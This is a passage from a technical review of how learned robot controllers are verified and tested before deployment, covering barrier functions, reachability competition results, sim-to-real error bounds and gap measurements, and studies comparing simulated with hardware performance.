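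This also catches the overheating motor from the previous section, if the model includes temperature. At 60 degrees above room temperature the motor is still warming, so the set of states at or below that temperature isn't invariant. The proof therefore fails, which reveals the overheating without the need to simulate half an hour of work.

An invariance proof covers only the limit it was written for. The clamped candidate from the first section could be proved to stay within a state limit of 0.6, even though its commands are violent.

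The permitted states themselves often do not form an invariant set. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but no command can save it. A control barrier function describes a smaller set that leaves such states out. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and for which some available command always satisfies

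h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x(k))

where γ is a chosen number above 0 and at most 1. If h starts positive, it can shrink by at most the share γ per tick, so it never becomes negative. For the car, if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, h could be the distance to the wall minus v²/16, the braking distance at speed v. At 20 metres a second the car must then be at least 25 metres away.

A limit layer can enforce this condition by carrying out the permitted command closest to the controller's command, and one such filter has flown on a fighter jet. On the toy machine, let h = 0.5 − |x| and γ = 0.2. At x = 0.3, h is 0.2, so the next h must be at least 0.16. The candidate's command of −0.66 would take x to −0.36 and h to 0.14, so the filter changes the command to −0.64. With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be inside the limit, as in the filter of Dalal and colleagues.

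*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) reviews the drawbacks of safety filters that use barrier functions. These functions are hard to design for robots in complicated surroundings, so engineers tend to use simple, overcautious ones. The filter and the controller can also conflict and leave the machine stuck at an unintended resting point. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backwards from the forbidden states to find exactly which states are still recoverable, but it requires more computation. A fail-safe controller takes over at the edge of the recoverable set.

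Vlantis and colleagues use the enclosure during training. Their method divides the robot's surroundings into cells, encloses the states that the robot can reach from each cell, and penalises the network if an enclosure overlaps an obstacle. Some overlap may remain after training, but its size limits how far the robot can intrude into the obstacle, at least in the model. They tested the method only in simulation.

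### What verification tools could prove in 2026

The best recent picture comes from a yearly competition in which research groups run their tools on the same problems and the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools, named CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 problems with neural-network controllers. Five of the problems give an idea of the range:

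| Problem | State variables | Ticks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | all four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 20 | three tools found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | only CORA proved it, from a smaller starting box |
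| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no tool proved it from the full starting box |

Whether a proof succeeds can depend heavily on the size of the starting box. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a box one hundredth of the full width in each of six directions, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA's box for the cart and pole was 40 per cent of the full width in each of four directions, or about 2.6 per cent of the volume. The organisers suspect that the frequent control steps make this problem hard, since each step adds some excess to the enclosure.

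Simulated runs of the docking problem looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". The organisers attributed the difficulty to the safety limit, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The Franka arm has the same sort of limit, since its joints must slow down near their stops. JuliaReach produced a proof after the range of starting speeds was halved.

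The networks each have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas UniLab's humanoid controller takes at least 154 inputs. The returning tools could settle almost the same set of problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them. For now, proofs about the full closed loop suit small controllers on machines with simple equations.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. One problem includes two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. The designers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A team that expects to need a proof would do well to plan for it before training.

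The results on two more problems also depended on the assumptions. For a single pendulum, three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem states, and proved that the pendulum meets its limit. Immrax, which can only model a controller that updates continuously, found a violation. In the other problem, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

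### How model error adds up over a run

Each of these proofs is about a model. If the car brakes more weakly than the model assumes, as in the test by Dietrich and colleagues, the barrier function will classify states as safe when the car cannot avoid the wall from them, even though the proof's logic is correct. Simulated tests have the same weakness, so for both, engineers need to know how far the real machine can drift from the model over a whole run.

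Suppose the machine and the model start in the same state and use the same controller. Let e(k) be the distance between their states after k ticks. Two things can increase this distance. At each tick, the model's equations are wrong by some amount, at most d. The closed loop also acts on the distance that already exists. If the same equations run from two nearby states, the distance between them after one tick is at most L times what it was before. Together, these give

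e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + d

Since e(0) is zero, e(1) is at most d, e(2) is at most d + Ld, and e(3) is at most d + Ld + L²d. After T ticks the sum is

e(T) ≤ d · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = d · (1 − L^T) / (1 − L)

When L is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to d · T. With d = 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Ticks | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 |
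| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | about 21,000 |

At L = 0.9, the loop removes a tenth of the existing deviation at every tick, so the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the run. At L = 1.01, the loop amplifies errors by 1 per cent per tick. This growth is barely noticeable over ten ticks, but it makes the bound useless over 1,000.

L describes the machine and the controller together, so the same simulator can be good enough for one controller and useless for another. The incumbent on the toy machine halves every deviation, so L is 0.5 and a model error of 0.01 per tick adds up to at most 0.02. The unclamped candidate has L = 1.2, and with the same model error, the bound on its accumulated error passes 0.5 at tick 14.

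These are worst cases, and a machine can stay much closer to its model than the bound suggests. L must hold for the most sensitive pair of states in the region, even if the machine rarely visits them. For a legged robot, L can be very large around the moment a foot touches the ground, because a small difference in height determines whether the foot is already pushing.

### Testing against tighter limits

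Testers can use the bound to set a stricter limit in simulation. If x must stay within 0.5 of zero on the real machine, and its real value can differ from its simulated value by at most 0.1, testers require x to stay within 0.4 in simulation. For any run that passes this test, x would also stay within 0.5 on the real machine if the machine started from the same state and met the same disturbances.

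Testers must also tighten the command limits, because the controller on the real machine receives slightly different states than in simulation and so sends slightly different commands. If a change in the state changes the command by at most K times as much, testers lower the limit on each command by K times the maximum deviation between simulated and real states. They lower the limit on the change in command between ticks by twice that amount, since both commands may be off. For the incumbent, K is 0.5 and the deviation is at most 0.02, so a command limit of 1 becomes 0.99.

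In the previous section, α stood for the amount by which the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one. With tightened limits and a true bound on the deviation, α is zero, so the bound on failure probability from the clean simulated runs also holds for the machine. But at L = 1.01 and d = 0.01, the deviation bound reaches 0.5 by tick 41. If the limit is 0.5, no simulated run that lasts longer can pass, so the testers need a better model, a shorter horizon or a controller that corrects errors faster.

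The testers still have to find d, and the equations alone can't provide it. They have to run the real machine.

### Measuring the gap with paired runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the simulator's error on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can operate remotely. They model both kinds of robot as a unicycle, a point that moves forward at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate.

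For each measurement, they drive the robot to a random place, record its state and give it a random command. They then compare the robot's state one model step later with the state the unicycle model predicts from the same start and command. A model step is 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one. Between measurements they let the robot continue for a while, so that the starting states are roughly independent. The estimated gap is the largest difference among N measurements.

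The probability attached to the gap comes from the zero-failure bound, applied to single steps instead of whole runs. For the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a gap of 0.198, which should cover at least 99.5 per cent of steps drawn in the same way, with 95 per cent confidence. Akella and colleagues compared this gap with all 2,400 measurements they had collected, and it did lie above the 99.5th percentile. For the four-legged robot they took 100 measurements, enough to cover at least 97 per cent of steps with the same confidence.

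The 0.198 figure combines metres and radians. In one step, the model can move at most 6.6 millimetres and turn at most 0.104 radians, so most of the gap is presumably an error in heading. This is a large error for one step, because by the formula above, even a loop with L = 0.9 could accumulate a deviation of nearly 2, and the arena is only 2 metres wide.

So instead of tightening the limits, they add a random disturbance to the unicycle at every step, drawn uniformly from all disturbances no larger than the gap, and test controllers on this noisier model. The task is to reach a goal within 200 steps without a collision. The wheeled robot faces ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the four-legged robot faces five fixed obstacles. For each robot, they tried at least ten sets of controllers before finding one that succeeded in at least 99 per cent of random scenarios, with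 95 per cent confidence. The paper gives the number of scenarios in this test as 300 in one place and 500 in another. Choosing among this many candidates weakens the stated confidence, as in the previous section, but the result held when they ran the final controllers through 20,000 scenarios.

On hardware, the wheeled robots then completed 40 random scenarios and the four-legged robot completed 10, all without a failure or further tuning. These results are encouraging, but by themselves they rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent for the wheeled robots and about 26 per cent for the four-legged robot.

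The rest of the case depends on the simulation, where the inference from single steps to whole runs is weak. If 0.5 per cent of steps exceed the gap, independently of one another, only about 37 per cent of 200-step runs will stay within it. For the four-legged robot, where 3 per cent of steps are allowed to exceed the gap, the same calculation gives 0.2 per cent. A run that exceeds the gap will not necessarily end in a collision, but the guarantee no longer applies to it.

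Random disturbances also do less harm than many real errors, because they partly cancel out. Over 200 steps without correction, independent sideways errors between −d and d typically add up to about 8d, while the error from a wheel that always pulls left by d adds up to 200d. A robot with such a fault would pass every check on single-step error and could still end up much further off course than in almost any simulated run.

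The controllers in these trials do not appear to have been learned. But the procedure does not require knowledge of the controller's internals, so testers could apply it unchanged to a neural network, as long as the network's commands and the resulting states resemble those in the measurements.

### Measuring the gap in the result of a run

Comparing whole runs avoids adding up errors tick by tick. The same three researchers, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, had done this in an earlier study of a walking robot, the Unitree A1. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) gives each run a pass margin, which is positive if the robot meets its specification and negative if it doesn't. The specification is that, after a command to walk at a set speed, the robot must not overshoot by more than a fixed amount in the first half second and must then stay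 close to that speed for one more second. The gait controller is again hand-designed.

The method searches for the commanded speed with the lowest average margin in simulation, and separately for the speed at which the simulated and real margins differ most. Each search fits a statistical model to the runs so far and next tries a speed that could have the worst value under that model, which keeps the number of hardware runs small. Subtracting the largest difference from the lowest simulated margin gives a lower bound on the real margin and is another form of the tightened-limit test.

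In the laboratory, the lowest simulated margin was 0.014, so the robot barely passed in simulation. The largest difference was 0.105, which puts the lower bound on the real margin at 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The real robot failed, with a margin of −0.0454 in its worst run, when it walked forward at full speed. The bound did not strictly predict this failure, because it also allowed a real margin above zero. But a tester who required the simulated margin to exceed the largest difference would have rejected the gait instead of approving it based on the simulation alone.

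Akella and colleagues think the likely cause was the battery, whose voltage drops as it discharges, so that the motors can no longer reach full speed. Battery charge is another slow variable that short runs from a fresh start tend to miss. Outdoors, the failures came from slipping. The largest difference rose to 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees, and grass and sand gave nearly equal values. A gap measured in the laboratory would therefore have been too small for the ramp, even with the same robot and gait. Because the study measures the gap in the pass margin, its figures also apply only to this specification and to runs of 1.5 seconds.

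### A gap that depends on the state

A single bound on the simulator's error has to be large enough for the worst state and command, which makes a test needlessly strict everywhere else. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces it with a function γ(x, u), represented by a neural network, that bounds the error in the next state for each state x and command u. The paper's controllers come from a conventional design program.

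They compare two models on a fine grid of states and commands and train the network to output a value at least as large as every error they find. To cover the points between, they need limits on how quickly the error and the network's output can change. They multiply these limits by the grid spacing and add the result to γ. Unlike the Robotarium figure, the bound then holds for every state and command in the region, provided that the limits are correct. They estimate the limit for the error from data, so it is uncertain.

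The allowance for points between grid points can be large. For a wheeled robot that can move sideways, the fitted gap on the grid is at most 0.11 metres per 0.3-second step, and the paper's constants give an allowance of about 0.2 metres. A finer grid would reduce the allowance, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half for a model with only two state variables.

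In their test, a controller designed using only the simple equations steered the robot into an obstacle in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. A controller designed to tolerate errors up to γ reached the target. In another simulator, PyBullet, only the second kind of controller kept a pendulum's angle within its limits.

Detailed simulators often include random sensor noise and imperfect actuators, so the same command from the same state can have different results. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) first designed a controller for a small wheeled robot using an earlier gap function that assumed a deterministic simulator. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting state. Their new function bounds the difference between the simple model and the simulator's average next state, which they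 estimate from 1,000 repetitions at each grid point. The controller they designed with it had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The formal guarantee is weaker than that record. It holds with a probability of 95.95 per cent and covers only the average trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle even when many individual runs hit it. The 1,000 collision-free runs support a stronger claim, that the collision rate is at most 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only in Gazebo and from that one starting state.

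Both of these gap functions measure the distance between simple equations and a detailed simulator, and both papers leave measurement on real data to future work. The error of the simple equations on the real robot is at most their error against the simulator plus the simulator's error against the robot. Nobody has yet measured the simulator's error for these robots.

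## Experiments that ran the same controller in simulation and on hardware

The gap measurements in the previous section compare a model's predicted motion with the machine's real motion. Engineers can also score several controllers in simulation and on the real machine, then check how well the two sets of scores agree. This method works for any kind of controller and needs no equations, but every controller has to run on hardware, where a single run can take several minutes.

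### Correlation and ranking errors

Suppose N controllers have scores s₁ to s_N in simulation and r₁ to r_N on hardware, where a score is usually a success rate. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here s̄ and r̄ are the average scores. The correlation is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, about 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if the real scores fall in a straight line as the simulated scores rise.

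The other measure, mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, counts errors of ranking and weights them by how much they matter:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · [1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0]

Suppose three controllers succeed in 90, 80 and 60 per cent of real runs. If the simulator swaps the top two, the largest ranking error is 0.1 for each of those two and zero for the third, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. If the simulator reverses the whole order, the MMRV is about 0.27.

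A simulator can have perfect scores on both measures and still be badly wrong about how often controllers fail:

| Controller | Failures in simulation | Failures on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 40% |

The correlation here is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but all three controllers fail ten times as often on hardware as in simulation. An engineer can use this simulator to choose the best controller. But if the pass rule allows a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, all three controllers will pass in simulation and then break the rule on hardware.

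Correlations from a handful of controllers are also imprecise. The usual 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from −0.45 to almost 1 with four controllers, and from 0.59 to 0.98 with nine. Adding a controller that fails both in simulation and on hardware will raise the correlation, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between the current controller and a slightly better one.

### Controllers that learned to slide along walls

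In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared runs in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, with runs on a small wheeled robot. They trained nine neural networks in simulation to drive the robot to a given point, varying the sensors and simulator settings. They then set up cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. Each network drove five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the copy. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones. A run lasted at most 200 commands, such as a quarter-metre step or a 30-degree turn, and succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

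When the simulator used essentially the same settings as a public competition held that year, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Eight of the nine controllers succeeded in nearly all their simulated runs, but their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues also scored path efficiency, which is zero for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The correlation for this score was 0.603, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

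Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many video games also use sliding because it makes movement smoother for human players. The controllers had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so some paths were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot cannot take these shortcuts because a bump sensor stops its wheels on contact.

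Kadian and colleagues then reran the simulations with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no random error, reaching 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5. They needed no new hardware runs because only the simulator had changed.

The improved figures are probably too favourable, since Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine controllers and room that they then reported on. Oddly, the simulator matched the real robot best with no movement error added, even though real robots do have movement errors. Kadian and colleagues take this as a sign that their error model didn't reflect the real robot. Still, removing the sliding fixed a fault that engineers could see and explain, so at least part of the gain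 should carry over to other rooms.

Controllers that score higher in simulation can score lower on hardware. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real scores on four tasks for a robot arm and a three-fingered hand, using controllers trained on real demonstrations. The correlation was −0.475 for a standard simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations the researchers built to match the real set-up.

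### Robot arms that work from camera images

Many newer arm controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Testing these controllers in simulation is harder because the simulator needs realistic images as well as accurate physics. According to *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SIMPLER, a simulator published in 2024, was the first to show that this could be done for controllers trained on real robots. SIMPLER placed the background from a real photograph behind the simulated arm. This works only for a fixed camera, and most newer controllers also use a camera on the arm's wrist.

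PolaRiS rebuilds the whole scene in three dimensions. A user films the workspace for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a model that can be rendered from any angle and solid shapes for the physics engine. Another program generates 3D models of the movable objects from photographs. Setting up a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes, each with one task, such as stacking blocks or putting food in a bowl. Each controller made 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per task. The paper's text names four controllers but its table of settings lists five, so there were 480 to 600 real runs. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 over the six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. They also tested the controllers on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes. Nearly all the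 controllers succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of LIBERO runs, although some did well on the real arm and others badly. Success scores in Habitat had also bunched near the top.

The high correlation depended on retraining the controllers first. Before scoring a controller in simulation, Jain and colleagues trained it for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of real demonstrations and simulated ones from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the controllers accurately, but too much retraining lowered it again. They traced the problem to the images. When they gave one controller simulated images while the real arm moved, its performance dropped by about 25 per cent, but it did as well as before with real images and simulated arm motion.

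Retraining is reasonable for comparing training methods but awkward for approving a particular candidate, because the simulated score then measures the retrained controller instead. The paper does not say whether the hardware runs used the original weights or the retrained ones.

A learned video model can replace a physics simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) retrained Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, on robot data. Given the current camera images and the movements the controller has requested, the model generates the next camera images. The controller then responds to those images, so the test runs in closed loop without hand-written physics equations.

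Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including later tests in altered scenes, the study had more than 1,600 real runs. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. For the best version, the researchers also compared altered conditions, such as a new tablecloth, a soft toy on the table or an unfamiliar object to pick up. Across those conditions, the correlation was 0.86 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.06.

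A generated video can contain errors that a physics engine cannot produce. In one example, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, and the method cannot yet generate consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more, so it cannot reveal faults that take half an hour to appear, like the overheating motor described earlier.

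### Task success and safety violations

These studies mostly scored how well the robot did its job. Kadian and colleagues measured success and path length. They ended a run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, so a run with a few dozen collisions could still count as a success. Jain and colleagues gave partial credit for stages such as reaching, lifting and placing an object. Neither study reported how often a controller broke a limit on speed, force or position. A good correlation between simulated and real task success doesn't show that the simulator would predict those violations, because an arm can put a cup in the right place while exceeding its torque limit.

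Choromanski and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour by using image-editing software to add hazards to a scene, then running the controller in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. They recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This shows that testing in the video model can reveal real hazards without putting anyone at risk. But they report examples but no rates, so the results do not show how often the controller is unsafe or how many hazards this testing missed.

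### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, engineers can measure the error on a few real runs and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method for this called SureSim. Testers draw scenarios at random and run all of them in simulation. They then pick a small random subset and run those on hardware too. In its simplest form, with n paired scenarios and N further simulated ones, the estimate of the real score is

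(average simulated score in the N runs) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n pairs)

Suppose a controller succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs. In the same 50 further scenarios, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times on hardware. Simulation overstates the success rate by 5 runs in 50, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the hardware success rate is 90 − 10 = 80 per cent.

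The 50 real runs alone also give 80 per cent, because the candidate's success rate was the same in the paired simulations as in the 1,000 others. The simulation changes the estimate only when those two rates differ. If the candidate had succeeded in 47 of the 50 paired simulations (94 per cent), those scenarios would have been easier than average, and the estimate would be 90 + (80 − 94) = 76 per cent.

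In the original example, the benefit is in the margin of error, and it depends on how many pairs disagree. There must be at least five, since the totals differ by five. But there could be more, if the candidate sometimes failed in simulation and succeeded on hardware. The usual large-sample formula gives these 95 per cent margins:

| Evidence | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real runs alone | 80% | ±11 points |
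| with simulation, 5 pairs disagree | 80% | ±9 points |
| with simulation, 15 pairs disagree | 80% | ±15 points |

With 5 disagreements, testers would need about 85 real runs to get the same margin without simulation, so the simulator saves them 35 real runs. The benefit disappears at about 8 disagreements, and with 15 they would do better to ignore the simulator. Running more simulations barely helps, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even a million simulated runs would reduce the smaller margin only from 8.5 to 8.3 points.

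SureSim uses a more cautious calculation that remains valid for small numbers of runs. Badithela and colleagues tested it on a real arm that had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit for results such as a firm grasp followed by a failed release. With 60 pairs and up to 700 extra simulations, the method reduced the number of hardware runs needed by more than 25 per cent for a controller trained on a single task and by more than 20 per cent for a more general one. The correlations within the pairs were about 0.7 and 0.6 respectively.

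In another test, the general controller started from easier positions and had an average real score of 0.983. The correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05, and the simulations did not reduce the number of hardware runs needed. The few remaining real failures had little to do with the simulated ones. The same is likely to be true of a controller that is nearly ready for service, so the method helps least at the stage when testers are keenest to avoid hardware runs.

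The correction also assumes that the extra simulations come from the same scenario distribution as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from an online collection because they did not have thousands of real objects with matching computer models. In the test with a correlation of about 0.6, the controller's simulated score was 0.820 on the copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The formula gives a corrected score of about 0.78, compared with 0.825 in the real runs. If the extra objects were harder to pick up, the correction made the estimate worse.

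Paired runs can also give a value for α, the allowance introduced earlier for how much the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one. This excess is at most the probability that a scenario fails on hardware but passes in simulation. If that happens in none of 50 random pairs, the zero-failure bound limits α to at most 5.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Training and testing in one loop

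The controllers in these comparisons had not passed any safety test before they ran on hardware. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) makes a safety test part of training. The experiments use a cartpole, which is a cart on a rail that has to keep a pole upright, and a quadrotor that has to fly to a given point and hover. Both receive 50 commands a second.

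The limits are hard constraints over a finite horizon, so a run fails if it violates any of them at any tick. The cart must stay within 0.35 metres of the centre and below 2 metres a second, the pole must stay less than 0.8 radians from upright, and the force on the cart must stay under 10 newtons. The quadrotor has similar limits on position, speed, tilt, rotation and the thrust of each rotor.

Training starts from a region of starting states that a conventional proof can handle. Curcio and colleagues replace the machine's equations with a linear approximation and design a simple linear controller for it. They then compute an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of states, that this controller never leaves. It is a forward invariant set, as in the previous section, but the proof ignores everything that the linear approximation leaves out. They then train a neural network in the full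 simulator, in a loop:

1. Draw starting states from the region, keep a representative selection, and add a random disturbance to each.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, run them on the scenarios where the current network does worst, and shift its weights towards the copies that did best. Violations count against a copy.
3. Once the network meets every limit on the selected scenarios, test it on new random scenarios from the whole region.
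4. If any run violates a limit or scores below a set minimum, add that scenario to the training set, train again and restart the test from zero.
5. If the test finds no such run, enlarge the region along one axis and repeat. If no network passes on the larger region, go back to the last one that did and try the next axis.

The loop ends when no axis can grow further. It produces a network and a region such that, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of runs starting in that region would fail. Establishing this with the zero-failure bound requires 459 runs with no failures.

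The loop correctly restarts the count after each change, but the 99 per cent figure applies to a single attempt. Because the loop makes many attempts, the result is weaker, just as it would be after choosing among many candidates.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for the cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, both regions grew by an average factor of about 1.57 along each axis, and the quadrotor's ratio is higher because it has 12 state variables while the cartpole has four. The certified region guarantees no violations over any horizon, but only for the linear approximation. The larger region comes from the full simulator and allows up to 1 per cent of runs to fail within a fixed horizon.

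Curcio and colleagues ran the same test on four networks trained by standard reinforcement learning, and all four failed on both machines. On the original region, they violated limits in 2.55 to 13.66 per cent of cartpole runs and 5.26 to 47.62 per cent of quadrotor runs. Their average scores in training had levelled off at similar values, so the training curves alone would not have revealed these failures.

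### The hardware trials

Only controllers with some form of guarantee went on to the real machines. These were the linear controller, a network trained without sensor noise, and another trained with random errors in its sensor readings and commands. Both networks had passed the test on the enlarged region. On the cartpole, each controller had to bring the cart back to the centre from three distances, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. A run lasted 1,000 ticks, or 20 seconds. The settling times, in ticks, were:

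| Starting distance | Fan | Linear controller | Network trained without noise | Network trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | on | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | on | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | on | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The network trained with noise settled in under two seconds every time. The other two took most of the run in nearly every case.

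All three controllers first flew three times each in Gazebo, in a detailed simulation from the drone's manufacturer, and did about equally well. They then flew the real quadrotor between a series of points in a cage 4 metres wide. The network trained with noise flew most smoothly, the other network was faster but less accurate, and the linear controller was slow and failed when the fan was on. These differences had not appeared in Gazebo, although only the real flights included the fan.

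Curcio and colleagues report scores, completion times and tracking errors for the hardware runs, but not the number of violations, so the trials don't directly test the claim that at most 1 per cent of runs break a limit. Some of the limits also fit the real set-up poorly. The simulated test lets the quadrotor move up to 4 metres either way along each horizontal axis, a range of 8 metres, but the real cage is only 4 metres wide, so a flight could stay within every simulated limit and still hit the netting.

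The simulated runs may also have been shorter than the hardware runs, but the paper does not state their length. The lowest simulated cartpole scores were around 450, while hardware runs of 1,000 ticks scored 964 to 996. If both use the same reward per tick, the simulated runs lasted about 500 ticks, and the guarantee covers only the first half of each hardware run.

### Does a larger verified region predict success on hardware?

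Curcio and colleagues claim that, before a controller runs on a real machine, the size of its verified region indicates how good it is. This would be useful because engineers could compute the size entirely in simulation. Their main evidence is a comparison of networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the test only on a small region, with networks from the final stage.

| Machine | Training | First-stage network | Final-stage network |
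|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | without noise | failed to stabilise | succeeded |
| Cartpole | with noise | succeeded, less steadily | succeeded |
| Quadrotor | without noise | did not finish the course | succeeded |
| Quadrotor | with noise | crashed | succeeded |

All four final-stage networks succeeded, compared with one of the four from the first stage. The other three first-stage networks had passed a statistical test at 99 per cent confidence but failed as soon as the conditions changed. A larger region would plausibly help because errors in the simulator push the real machine off its simulated path, and a controller that can recover from more states will cope with larger errors.

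The quadrotor half of this comparison took place in Gazebo, so it shows only that the final-stage networks transfer better from one simulator to another, which is weaker evidence than a flight. The paper does not state outright whether the cartpole half used the real cart. The first-stage cartpole network trained with noise completed its task, so a large region is not essential, contrary to the paper's claim.

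The final-stage networks had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios. Either difference could explain their success even if the region's size had no effect. A fairer comparison would train one network on the small region for as long as the other trains on growing regions.

Other results in the same paper count against the claim. The two final-stage cartpole networks passed the test on the same enlarged region, but on the real cart, one took about 10 to 16 times as long to settle as the other. Only one of them had been trained with noise, and the size of the region does not reflect that difference. The linear controller completed the course in Gazebo, where both first-stage networks failed, although no controller had a smaller region. In the hardest cartpole trial, with the fan on and the cart starting 0.28 metres from the centre, the linear controller also settled far sooner than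 the network trained without noise.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that enlarging the region during training tends to produce better controllers. To show that region size predicts success on hardware, researchers would need a study like the one by Kadian and colleagues, with perhaps ten networks verified on regions of different sizes and each tested in the same set of real runs. They could then correlate region size with real success rate and count the violations.

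## Judging a candidate from data of the machine in service

A machine in service provides evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator. Records of its sensor readings and the incumbent controller's commands reflect real friction, delays and weather, including effects that nobody has modelled. Using these records to judge a candidate adds no risk, because the candidate doesn't control the machine. But engineers want to know what would happen after the candidate's commands, and the records show only what happened after the incumbent's.

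### Shadow running and log replay

Log replay runs the candidate on recorded data instead of the live data used in shadow running, and it is faster. A plant that takes a command every five minutes has about 105,000 ticks a year, and a candidate that needs a tenth of a second per tick can replay them in about three hours. Shadow running takes as long as the period of service it covers, but it also tests the live data feed and the computer that will run the candidate.

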